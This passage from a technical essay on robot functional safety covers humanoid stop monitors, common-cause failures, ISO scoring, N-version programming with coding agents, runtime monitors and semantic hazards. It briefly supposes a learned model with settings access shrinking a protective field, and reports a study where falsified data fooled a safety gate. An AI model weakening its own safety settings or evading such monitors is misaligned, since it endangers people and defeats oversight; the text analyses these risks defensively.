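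The robot also can't freeze mid-step. It has to put its foot down first, and braking too hard could topple it. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely from its current state. In simulation, unsafe stops typically happened when the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, because the stop routine moved the arms to a fixed posture regardless of the surroundings. An integrator should therefore check whether the robot could hit nearby furniture or people as it moves into its stopping posture.

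At its most cautious setting, the network recognised 99.4% of the unsafe states in simulation but also classified 38% of safe states as unsafe. The paper argues that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2. This confuses a detection rate with the rate of dangerous failures, which SIL 2 limits to 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour, a network that missed one in 160 would exceed that limit by a factor of about 6,000. In five new runs on the real robot, at a different setting, the network recognised 94% of unsafe states.

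Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained the stopping movement and two networks that predict whether it will work. The movement succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated cases but became much less reliable at around 2 to 3 m/s. If either network predicts failure, the robot switches to damping, which makes the joints resist movement but no longer balances the robot.

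In a separate test of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall. The two networks wrongly approved only 31 of these, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. With the networks, the robot would therefore end up on the ground 2,288 times instead of 797. This improves safety only if a damped descent is much gentler than a failed attempt to stop. Long and colleagues leave the design of a better fall controller to others.

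The team also tried five movements on a real G1, 30 times each, and triggered the stop near the most difficult moment. The stop failed one to three times for each of the three easiest movements, about half the time for the second-hardest, and 28 of 30 times for the hardest. These counts are less reliable because the team hadn't recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the output of the networks under test.

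### Bringing the robot down gently

A balanced standstill is not enough for an emergency stop, because ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. A humanoid can meet this requirement without a dangerous fall if it sits or kneels before the power goes off. Lowering its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.3 m would reduce the energy available in a fall from about 570 J to 190 J.

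The descent needs power, which may have failed. Drives that use 500 W for two seconds need 1,000 J, or about 0.3 watt-hours, which a small backup battery or a capacitor could supply. The controller and sensors would also need backup power, and backup power wouldn't help if the controller had crashed.

Damping needs less control, but damping alone can't keep a robot upright, because it only resists movement and produces no torque when the robot is standing still. Synapticon proposes "Safe Active Damping" in place of STO and says that it does keep the robot upright. Rainbow Robotics makes a legged robot whose emergency stop puts all joints into high damping, and warns in the manual that the robot "may settle to the floor".

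An exclusion zone keeps people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them. Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground. A 1.8 m humanoid with the same stopping distance would need a zone with a radius of at least 2.8 m, or about 25 m² of floor, before adding any distance for outstretched arms or an approaching person. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper* describes a version of Synapticon's proposal in which the zone adapts to where the robot could fall. That could save space, but the prediction would have to be as reliable as any other part of the safety function.

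The committee draft of ISO 25785-1 groups robots by how they stay upright. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", however many legs, wheels or arms they have. Carole Franklin told ZDNet Korea that it is hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid, but that all these robots share the hazard of falling when they lose power.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety-equipment company FORT Robotics, argues for graded responses, in which the robot slows down or changes its route early so that it rarely needs an emergency stop. Fewer emergency stops should mean fewer falls, but the robot still needs a safe response when slowing down or rerouting fails.

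Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, doubts that industry should accept this complexity at all. He has a commercial interest as chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells conventional arms. He argues that each additional joint adds parts that can fail, and that a power cut, a defect or a software error can turn a robot weighing over 30 kg into a falling hazard. If every joint worked 99.9% of the time and the robot needed all of them, a six-joint arm would work 99.4% of the time and a 30-joint humanoid 97%.

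Brandt's figure of about 200 degrees of freedom for a typical humanoid seems too high, since the G1 in the stopping experiments has 29. His main objection doesn't depend on that figure. On a flat factory floor, an arm on a wide, statically stable wheeled base can do many of the same jobs as a humanoid, and it stays upright when the power fails.

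## Checking how independent the safety layer is

The safety layer protects people from the learned model's mistakes only if it still works when the model fails. Suppose the model steers an arm towards a person once in 10,000 approaches, and the safety layer fails to stop the arm once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, about one approach in 10 million ends in a collision. If they often share a cause, so that the layer fails in half the cases where the model does, about one approach in 20,000 ends in a collision, which is 500 times as many.

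A common-cause failure occurs when two or more channels fail from one shared cause. Machinery standards deal with it mainly between the two channels of a single safety function. When a learned model directs the robot, someone also has to check whether one cause could make both the model and the whole safety layer fail.

### Six questions for an audit

An auditor can look for shared causes of failure by checking whether the safety layer and the learned model share sensors, computing hardware, power and network, configuration, actuators, or assumptions about the scene. A design that shares some of these may still be acceptable, but the auditor should find out how a single failure would affect both the safety layer and the model.

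Many mobile robots use one safety laser scanner for both navigation and protection. The scanner evaluates its protective field internally, so it can still stop the robot if the navigation computer crashes. But if the laser passes through a glass door left ajar, the door is missing from the navigation map and the robot drives towards it. The scanner doesn't stop the robot, because it can't detect the door in its protective field either. A bumper or an ultrasonic sensor would remove this dependency on the laser. To find other shared dependencies, the auditor can cover or unplug each sensor in turn and list the protections that remain.

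**Computing hardware.** If the software that limits the arm's speed runs on the same computer as the model, running out of memory can stall both while the motor controllers keep following the last command. At 1 m/s, the arm travels 2 m during a two-second stall.

A second computer of the same type can protect against a crash in the first, but not against a design fault they share. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a safety system made of separate computing units, each with its own memory and storage but all with the same Rockchip processor. A design fault in that processor could affect every unit. The system also uses deep learning to turn camera images directly into safety control signals, so the safety layer itself depends on a learned model.

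A shared power cut is usually harmless to people near an arm with working brakes, because the stop circuit needs a continuous signal to allow motion. A voltage surge is more dangerous because it can damage the output transistors of both channels so that they stay switched on.

A shared network can delay a stop message. For example, one uncompressed colour video stream at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second needs about 1.5 gigabits a second, more than an ordinary gigabit link can carry. Safety-rated network protocols handle delays by sending messages at fixed intervals, and the receiver stops the robot if one is late. An ordinary "stop" message has no such timeout, so if it is lost, the robot keeps running. The auditor can test this by flooding the network and then triggering a stop.

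**Configuration.** If someone tells the robot to stop pausing all the time, a model with access to the robot's settings could replace the 2.18 m protective field from the earlier example with one of 1.5 m. Every device would still work as specified, but the shorter field is long enough only for speeds up to 0.36 m/s, and the arm would still move at 1.0 m/s.

The safety controller should accept new settings only from an authorised person and only while the robot is stopped. The password for changing them shouldn't be on the model's computer. A checksum, a short number calculated from all the settings, lets the controller detect at each start whether any setting has changed since the robot passed its acceptance test. Remote updates need the same check if they can reach both the model and the safety controller.

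**Actuators.** The model and the safety layer normally move and stop the robot through the same joints. In many arms, the brake acts on the motor's side of the gearbox, so if the gear teeth break, the brake holds the motor still but the arm falls.

The model's behaviour can also wear out the parts that stop the robot. ISO rates wearing parts by B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. The dangerous failure rate per year is n / (10 × B10D), where n is the number of operations per year. A brake with a B10D of one million that closes four times an hour for 4,000 hours a year has a dangerous failure rate of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the model's behaviour causes 40 closings an hour, the rate rises to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the brake alone is then enough to exceed the limit for PL d. The brake also reaches the end of its permitted life after about six years instead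 of 62. The auditor should compare the number of stops in the robot's log with the number used in the reliability calculation.

**Assumptions about the scene.** Both the model and a scanner at shin height can miss a person on a ladder. The scan plane meets only the ladder's two rails, which may be narrower than the 70 mm that the scanner can reliably detect. The model may miss the person if its training images mostly show people standing on the floor. Self-tests wouldn't reveal the problem because neither system has broken down. The auditor needs a written list of each system's assumptions about people, objects and the floor, and should look for any that appear on both lists.

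### A safety section beside the AI processor

NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer for industrial and medical machines, is a useful test case because it puts AI processing and safety functions on one module. The safety section sits beside the processor that runs the AI models and has its own power, clocks and inputs. Separate clocks matter because a stopped clock freezes every circuit that depends on it, including any timer meant to detect the freeze.

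Chip designers call such a section a safety island. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) lists earlier examples, including NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin for vehicles. It has a separate Infineon microcontroller that meets ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety grade. On one Intel processor, the island's tasks include monitoring the temperature, reporting faults and running watchdog timers. A watchdog timer detects when the main processor stops responding, but it can't detect a dangerous movement command from a model if the processor is still responding on time.

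IGX Thor's separate safety section is largely independent of the AI processor in computing hardware and partly independent in power. It can keep working if the AI processor crashes. However, both are on the same module, so a coolant leak, a cracked circuit board or severe overheating could damage them together. Both may also draw power from the robot's main supply.

The integrator's wiring determines whether the safety section and the AI processor share sensors. If a safety laser scanner's output wires go directly to the safety section's inputs, the protective stop works without the AI processor. If the section instead receives a "nobody there" signal from a neural network, the stop depends on a signal that has no performance level, however reliable the section itself is. The auditor should also check whether software on the AI processor can change the section's firmware or settings. The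 safety section doesn't protect against a worn brake or a wrong assumption about ladders.

For a small mobile robot, running the AI and the safety functions on one module can save the space and cabling that a separate safety controller would need. A factory arm usually has a safety controller already, so moving the protective stop from there to the AI module would add a shared cause of failure for little benefit.

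### The common-cause score in ISO 13849-1

ISO 13849-1 uses a score to check whether a design includes enough measures against common-cause failure. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list the points.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation between signal paths | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 |
| Protection against excess voltage, pressure or current | 15 |
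| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Use of a failure analysis in the design | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintainers | 5 |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

A design needs at least 65 of the 100 points. Each measure earns all of its points or none, so a designer who separates most of the wiring but leaves one shared cable gets no points for separation.

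The measures other than separation and diversity add up to exactly 65 points, so two identical channels with their wires side by side could pass if the designer took every other measure. A design can also earn the 20 points for diversity in ways that do little to improve detection. Festo gives components from different manufacturers as an example of diversity, but two infrared scanners of different brands would both miss the glass door.

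Diversity in the logic is easier to achieve. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) uses a paper-cutting guillotine as its example of a PL e design, and the guillotine's two channels have different control logic.

The score compares the channels of one safety function with each other. A protective stop could get all 100 points even if the robot's learned model can rewrite the stop's settings. The score also doesn't depend on whether the safety requirements are right or how often the channels have actually failed together.

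A design that passes with 65 points does not get a worse PFH than one that scores 100. According to a technical report that ISO published in March 2026, the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 always assumes that 2% of dangerous failures have a shared cause. The report gives formulas for other percentages, but like the simplified method, they cover only random hardware failures. The standard has separate requirements for systematic failures, such as those caused by a software error or a badly chosen zone.

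ISO adds that common causes also affect single-channel designs with self-tests, because one fault can disable both a channel and the circuit that tests it. This applies to category 2 sensors such as ADAR One.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a longer checklist of 37 questions. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) point out that the standard doesn't explain the basis for the values it assigns to each answer. They add 33 questions, mostly about people and programmable controllers.

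Several questions on the combined list suit a robot audit well. Do the channels exchange any information beyond what they need for testing and voting? Do different people maintain them at different times? Did separate teams develop them from separate requirements? However good the wiring is, a technician who adjusts both channels on the same afternoon can make the same mistake on both.

### Why the shared cause dominates

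The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that engineers assume will also disable the redundant channel. Even when β is small, these shared failures can account for most of the cases in which both channels fail.

Take two channels, each with λ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, and a test every year (T = 8,760 hours). On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year, so the chance that a given channel has already failed at any moment is λT/2, or 0.44%. The other channel then fails at the rate λ. Either channel can be the first to fail, so they fail together by chance at a rate of

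2 × (λT/2) × λ = λ²T ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Shared causes add βλ. The table gives the contributions from chance failures and shared causes for four beta factors. It ignores the fact that chance failures decrease slightly as β rises.

| Beta factor | By chance, per hour | Shared cause, per hour | Total, per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| 2% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
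| 10% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| 15% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 15 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |

Independent failures and shared causes contribute equally when β = λT, which is about 0.9% here. At the standard's β of 2%, shared causes account for more than two-thirds of the total. At a β of 10%, they account for over 90% and move the pair from the PL e band to the PL d band.

More frequent testing barely helps at that point, because a monthly test would cut chance failures to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour but leave shared-cause failures at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A third identical channel wouldn't help against a cause that disables all three. Reducing β from 10% to 5% would remove 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, more than five times as many as eliminating all chance failures would.

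Field data suggest that 2% can be too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The researchers identified failures with a shared cause from the failure descriptions and discussions with operating staff. The table compares their proposed beta factors with those in the industry's 2013 data handbook.

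| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, with a shared cause | Beta factor, 2013 | Proposed beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

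The raw shares are even higher than the proposed beta factors. For shutdown valves, the share is 24% (68 of 279 failures). The beta factor is probably lower because a shared cause may affect only a few valves in a large group, and these may not include both valves of a redundant pair.

A robot designer shouldn't simply copy these values, because offshore equipment faces corrosion and may sit idle for months between tests, whereas a safety laser scanner tests itself continuously. The results also varied between installations, from no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups to a great many. Still, Hauge and colleagues had direct evidence of shared failures, whereas the 2% in ISO 13849-1 is a fixed assumption, so it would be sensible to repeat the PFH calculation with 10%. If the safety function then misses its required performance level, the designer needs better evidence of independence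 or a more diverse design.

### Independently written programs fail on the same inputs

Software has no random wear to make identical copies fail at different times, so designers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated errors. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program without communicating. The program used radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random ones. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The same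 team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, particularly in geometric calculations.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

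Many of the programs made the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that encloses them. The error appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems, so changing the programmer, supplier or language was not enough to prevent it.

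Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48. Without it, the programs would have averaged about 173 failures each. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and no group had more than 419. This suggests that almost every failing group contained two programs with the same error, so voting did not correct it.

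An earlier partial replication by Les Hatton used a different programming task and also found that the errors weren't independent. He argued that several versions could still be worthwhile.

This is a reason to use a second program in a robot's safety layer, but also a reason not to estimate how often both programs will fail by multiplying their failure rates. Unlike in a majority vote, either channel can trigger a protective stop by itself, so a single faulty channel can cause unnecessary stops but can't prevent a correct channel from stopping the robot. Both channels still fail if they contain the same mistake.

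### What a different physical principle can prevent

The experiments fit a simple model in which some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to software security, but the formula works equally well for two sensors:

P(both miss) = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance

The covariance is positive if both sensors tend to miss people in the same scenes. It is zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if scenes that are hard for one are easy for the other.

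Suppose lighting is poor in 1% of scenes. A camera-based detector misses people in 0.1% of the well-lit scenes and half of the poorly lit ones, or about 0.6% of all scenes. If two such detectors have errors that are unrelated apart from the lighting, both would miss the person in 0.25% of scenes. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 0.0036%, which is about 70 times too low.

If one camera is replaced with an ultrasonic sensor that also misses 0.6% of people but is unaffected by light, the covariance disappears, and both sensors miss the person in only 0.0036% of scenes. The ultrasonic sensor helps because it mostly misses different people than the remaining camera does, even though it misses them just as often.

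Using a second sensor that works on a different principle also protects against random faults that affect one technology, such as a bad batch of laser diodes. But some causes still affect both sensors. A black fur coat, for example, returns little light to a laser scanner and little sound to an ultrasonic sensor. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend diversity for this kind of system but warn against assuming that failures are independent. They advise estimating the correlation between failures from experiments where possible.

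Such an experiment can be done without waiting for rare double failures. If two sensors each missed one person in 1,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million scenes, and showing this directly would take about three million trials. Ghanem proposes a more practical test, again for software, which compares how often the checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses other errors.

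A robot integrator could collect 300 scenes in which the learned model missed a person and restage them in front of the safety sensor. If the sensor detects the person every time, its miss rate in such scenes is probably below 1%. However, the test only covers conditions that appear in the collection, so a set with no dark coats wouldn't reveal a problem with dark coats.

No choice of sensor can make up for a hazard that the designers never considered. If the hazard analysis leaves out long objects, a laser scanner and an ultrasonic sensor will both monitor the 2.98 m zone calculated for an empty gripper. An arm holding the broom from the earlier example needs a 3.84 m zone, so a person standing 3.2 m away is too close, but neither sensor will detect anyone in the zone it monitors. Ghanem makes the same point about software, where checks against a specification cannot detect errors in the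 specification itself.

A second hazard analysis, by people who haven't read the first, can find some of the hazards the first one missed. Knight and Leveson's result suggests it may not find them all, because people with similar training may overlook the same things. Someone who cleans or repairs the robot may notice more than another safety engineer would. Records of near misses at other sites are also useful, because they don't depend on anyone thinking of the hazard in advance.

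### What a monitor has to observe

A runtime monitor checks the robot's state or the model's next action while the robot is working, and intervenes if necessary. The main designs differ in how much information they need.

| Monitor | How it intervenes | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the robot when something enters a zone | Whether the zone is empty |
| Safety shield | Blocks or changes an unsafe command | Positions of the robot and obstacles, and the effect of the command |
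| Simplex architecture | Hands control to a simpler, verified controller | The same, and whether that controller can still recover |

Engineers can sometimes prove that a shield or a simplex architecture will keep the robot within its limits, but the proof doesn't establish that the monitor's information is accurate. Suppose a shield keeps a mobile robot at least 1 m from a workbench. If the robot's estimated position is off by 0.6 m, the robot can come within 0.4 m of the bench while the shield calculates a distance of 1 m. If the integrator knows that the error never exceeds 0.6 m, raising the shield's limit to 1.6 m will keep the robot at least 1 m away. However, learned localisation systems rarely have a guaranteed maximum error.

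Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research the assurance of critical systems, develop this into a general argument in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). They start from the premise that every system that interacts with its surroundings needs a model of them. They argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of that model if it is built by machine learning.

The usual solution is to put a simpler guard around the learned component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach because engineers can't understand a large neural network as thoroughly as a critical component requires. But the guard needs a model of the surroundings and can be no better than that model. If a neural network supplies the model, the guard also depends on a component that engineers can't understand thoroughly enough.

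In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local power grid in which operators receive requests to let solar installations feed in more power. A safety gate calculated whether each request would push the voltage too high, but it relied on the same estimate of the grid's state as the AI agent or other software that made the request. When an attacker falsified the solar installations' data, a gate with standard tests for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

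A second gate also added the expected rise to readings from independent meters and compared the result directly with the voltage limit. It approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. Its main drawback was that it rejected 22% of the safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit.

Xia also fed the same independent readings into the shared estimate instead of checking them separately. When both methods were set to reject the same number of safe requests, the shared estimate let through 32% of the unsafe requests and the separate check let through 8%. When the attacker adapted to each method, these figures rose to 78% for the shared estimate and 20% for the separate check.

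These percentages wouldn't carry over to a robot, because Xia's attacker chose false data to deceive the gate, while most of the robot's errors are accidental. The design rule still applies. Suppose a camera places a person at 2.0 m, a laser scanner measures 1.0 m, and the robot must stop if anyone is within 1.5 m. A scene map that gives the camera 80% of the weight would place the person at 1.8 m, so a monitor using the map would let the robot continue. A monitor using the scanner's reading directly would stop it. The scanner should therefore trigger the stop before its data go into any shared map.

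Bloomfield and Rushby's argument has a good answer when the hazard is a simple collision. A protective stop needs so little information that one sensor can supply it without machine learning, and engineers can test that sensor with objects of specified sizes and materials at specified distances. The ladder and the glass door show that even this small model of the surroundings can be wrong, but its errors are far easier to list than those of a network that interprets the whole scene.

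A second reply is that the learned component could become reliable enough. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object to this shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and want engineers to concentrate on the system around the model. Their priorities seem right for a robot that could crush somebody, because a measured distance is stronger evidence than a good record on past scenes. A better model still helps, because the robot then depends less often on its last protection.

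Simple distance sensors can't tell whether the gripper is holding a knife or a spoon, so a guard that treats the two differently needs more information, usually from a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need learned perception. They propose limiting the trust placed in it, for example by combining diverse components and several layers of defence.

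## Hazards that distance, speed and force do not reveal

Distance sensors can't detect what the gripper is holding, what a bottle contains or who is going to eat a meal. Many accidents in a kitchen or a laboratory depend on facts like these, so anyone specifying a safety layer needs a way to find such semantic hazards in advance.

### A test for any hazard

A hazard is semantic if no fixed threshold on distance, speed, force or position, chosen before anyone knows the task, could separate the safe case from the dangerous one. The non-learned safety layer can deal with any other hazard.

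A threshold has to stop the dangerous case and let the safe one continue. The 5.2 N limit that would keep a knife's pressure within bounds fails this test because it would also stop a robot from wiping a table.

For some hazards, no threshold can separate safe situations from dangerous ones. Let x stand for everything the safety layer measures, such as joint positions, speeds, forces and distances to nearby objects. A fixed rule is a function f(x) that returns either "go" or "stop". If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same x, the rule stops both or allows both. This is true of any rule based on x, including one that combines hundreds of thresholds, so separating the two situations requires information that x does not contain.

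Whether a position limit can prevent a hazard also depends on what the engineer knows beforehand. If a laptop is bolted to a desk, the engineer can define a keep-out zone above it, and a position limit will stop the robot from carrying cups of water over it. This doesn't work if people move the laptop every day, because the zone has no fixed place.

### The same motion with different objects

The easiest way to apply the test is to keep the robot's motion the same and change only an object or a person.

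**Water carried over a sink or a laptop.** An arm carries a 0.3 kg cup of water at 0.3 m/s, 20 cm above a surface, with nobody nearby. The distance, speed and force readings are the same whether the surface is a sink or a laptop, but a spill matters only over the laptop. A fixed limit on the cup's tilt could prevent that spill, but it would also block the safe task of emptying the cup into the sink.

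The safety layer could even cause the spill. If the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², as in the earlier stopping example, the water's surface tilts by about 14°. In a cup 8 cm wide, that tilt raises the water by 1 cm at the edge, and sloshing can raise it further.

**A cup or a knife handed to a person.** A minimum distance would prevent either handover, because the object has to reach the person's hand. The cup and the knife may weigh the same and arrive at the same speed, and the earlier blade calculation showed that a force limit doesn't distinguish them either. The robot has to recognise both the knife and which way it points. A knife offered handle first is usually safe to take, but turning it by 180° puts the blade in the person's palm.

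A robot pouring 100 ml of bleach into a bucket makes the same movement whether the bucket holds water or ammonia. With water, the bleach makes an ordinary cleaning solution, but with ammonia it releases toxic chloramine gas. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how much an instruction leaves out. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, but is unlikely to say so.

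Weighing the bucket wouldn't help a robot tell ammonia solution from water, because a 5% solution is only about 2% lighter than the same volume of water, and a slightly fuller bucket would hide the difference. Both liquids can also be clear, so a camera may not distinguish them once they are out of their bottles.

A robot serving food puts the same plate in the same place whether the person eating is an adult, an infant or someone with an allergy. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone who is allergic and handing uncut blueberries to a one-year-old. A height threshold might identify a standing toddler, but an infant in a high chair can be level with a seated adult.

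An allergy has no visible sign, so even perfect image recognition wouldn't reveal it, and someone has to tell the robot. A better vision model wouldn't solve the problem of spoiled milk either. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot that can't smell can't detect that milk has spoiled before serving it.

### Five kinds of missing information

These examples and others like them fall into five groups, according to what the safety layer would have to know.

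| Kind of hazard | Example | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Held object | A knife instead of a cup | What the object is and which part faces the person |
| Object combination | Bleach and ammonia | What both objects are, including their contents |
| Particular person | Peanuts for someone with an allergy | Facts about the person, some of them invisible |
| Delayed harm | A blanket left on a space heater | What will happen after the robot has finished |
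| Missing action | A mopped corridor without a warning sign | What the robot should have done |

If the danger comes from a held object, a stop at the right moment can still prevent the injury, but that moment is difficult to recognise. Dangerous combinations of objects are harder to recognise because each object may be harmless alone, so a list of dangerous objects isn't enough.

Harm can begin after the robot has finished the action that causes it. Suppose a robot puts a blanket on a heater that is switched off, and a thermostat turns the heater on an hour later. By then the robot may be in another room, and stopping it would not prevent the harm.

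A robot can endanger people by failing to act, but a protective stop assumes that a stationary robot is safe. For example, a robot might mop a corridor and then stand still, far from everyone, without putting out a warning sign. It would meet every limit on distance, speed and force while people walked onto the wet floor. A safety layer that can only block movements can't make the robot fetch the sign, and stopping the robot on its way to fetch it would prolong the danger.

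### How engineers normally supply the meaning

Factory robots handle blades, hot metal and chemicals, usually with a safety layer that can't recognise any of them. This works because an engineer has assessed the dangers of these objects in advance.

The introduction to ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, which is a large but harmless one. A threshold on size or weight would treat the tissues as more dangerous. An engineer who knows that a robot will handle hot bolts can fence off the robot and choose a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails. For tissues, the engineer might let people walk up to the arm. The resulting zones and limits are purely physical, but the engineer chose them based on what the robot would handle.

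The 2025 edition requires the integrator to include this judgement in the assessment. It defines a robot application as the robot system, its workpieces, its task program and the supporting machinery. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition concentrated on the robot system alone. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is safe to work beside when it handles one object may be dangerous when it handles another.

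A certificate for the arm does not cover most semantic hazards, because ISO (2025) leaves hazards created by the application, such as those from welding or laser cutting, to Part 2 of the standard.

To assess risk under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, the integrator identifies the hazards, then estimates and evaluates the risk of each. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 now lists 22 kinds of task to consider, up from 10. The 22 include commissioning, changes to the application, software integration and disposal.

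All this depends on knowing what the robot will do. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from robots built for one fixed task to general-purpose robots that work in open, changing surroundings. A general-purpose robot may receive a task that nobody foresaw when the integrator assessed the risks.

Assessing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. A cell that handles five workpieces in three tasks has 15 combinations, which an engineer could review in an afternoon. A home with 300 kinds of object has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. At one minute per pair, reviewing them would take about 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks, even without considering who is present or which room the robot is in. Each new kind of object would add at least 300 pairs.

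Even for industrial robots, ISO states that it can't list every significant hazard, because the applications vary too much. An integrator can still write a reasonably complete list for one cell. But if a learned model creates the task program from a spoken instruction, part of the application is undefined until someone gives that instruction. Under a strict reading of the standard, each new kind of task would be a change to the application that needs its own assessment. The integrator could avoid this by allowing only approved objects and tasks, but that would remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

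Two of the four matched pairs also fall outside ISO 10218-2. The standard excludes dangerous loads, which include bases such as bleach and ammonia, and it excludes household products, which include a robot that serves meals at home. An integrator who shows that a robot meets the standard has therefore shown nothing about either case.

### Where semantic hazards fit among other risks

Sinha and colleagues place semantic hazards in a broader taxonomy of risks from general-purpose robots. It has three main categories:

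- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation as well as on the robot's physical state. This category covers both physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and semantic safety.
- **Misalignment** means that the robot acts against people's values or preferences although the user means no harm. For example, it might crush a bag of chips while picking it up.
- **Adversarial actors** are people who misuse the robot or attack it. They might edit warning signs out of its camera images so that it enters a dangerous area.

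A threshold can stop only some of the hazards in each category. If an attacker makes the robot swing its arm at someone, the protective stop works just as it would after an innocent mistake. If the attacker tells the robot to combine bleach and ammonia in a bucket, the safety layer does nothing. A fixed force limit also fails to protect the bag of chips. A two-fingered gripper needs about 16 N per finger to hold a 1 kg wrench with a friction coefficient of 0.3. That much force might well crush the chips, but if the limit were low enough to protect them, the gripper would drop the wrench.

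Sinha and colleagues argue that there is no clear boundary between physical and semantic safety. They describe a spectrum with two dimensions, how much the safety judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. Recognizing a collision as dangerous requires little context and the harm is immediate, while recognizing the danger of a blanket on a heater requires much more context and the fire it may cause could come much later.

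A spectrum describes the hazards better than a division into two groups. The threshold test only determines whether a fixed rule can control a particular hazard with the information available. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods could eventually cover the whole spectrum, but integrators can already use certified sensors and stop circuits for immediate physical hazards.

### Building benchmarks from injury reports

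Engineers are likely to overlook unusual accidents when they list hazards from memory. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) therefore used records of real injuries for part of ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark for the models that direct robots. Their paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, defines semantic safety as the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

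The records come from a US surveillance system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year, each with a short description, from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. In one report, a mother gave her 10-year-old daughter a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead of the liquid she meant to give her. This is a real-life matched pair, because the spoon and the movement would have been the same with the right liquid.

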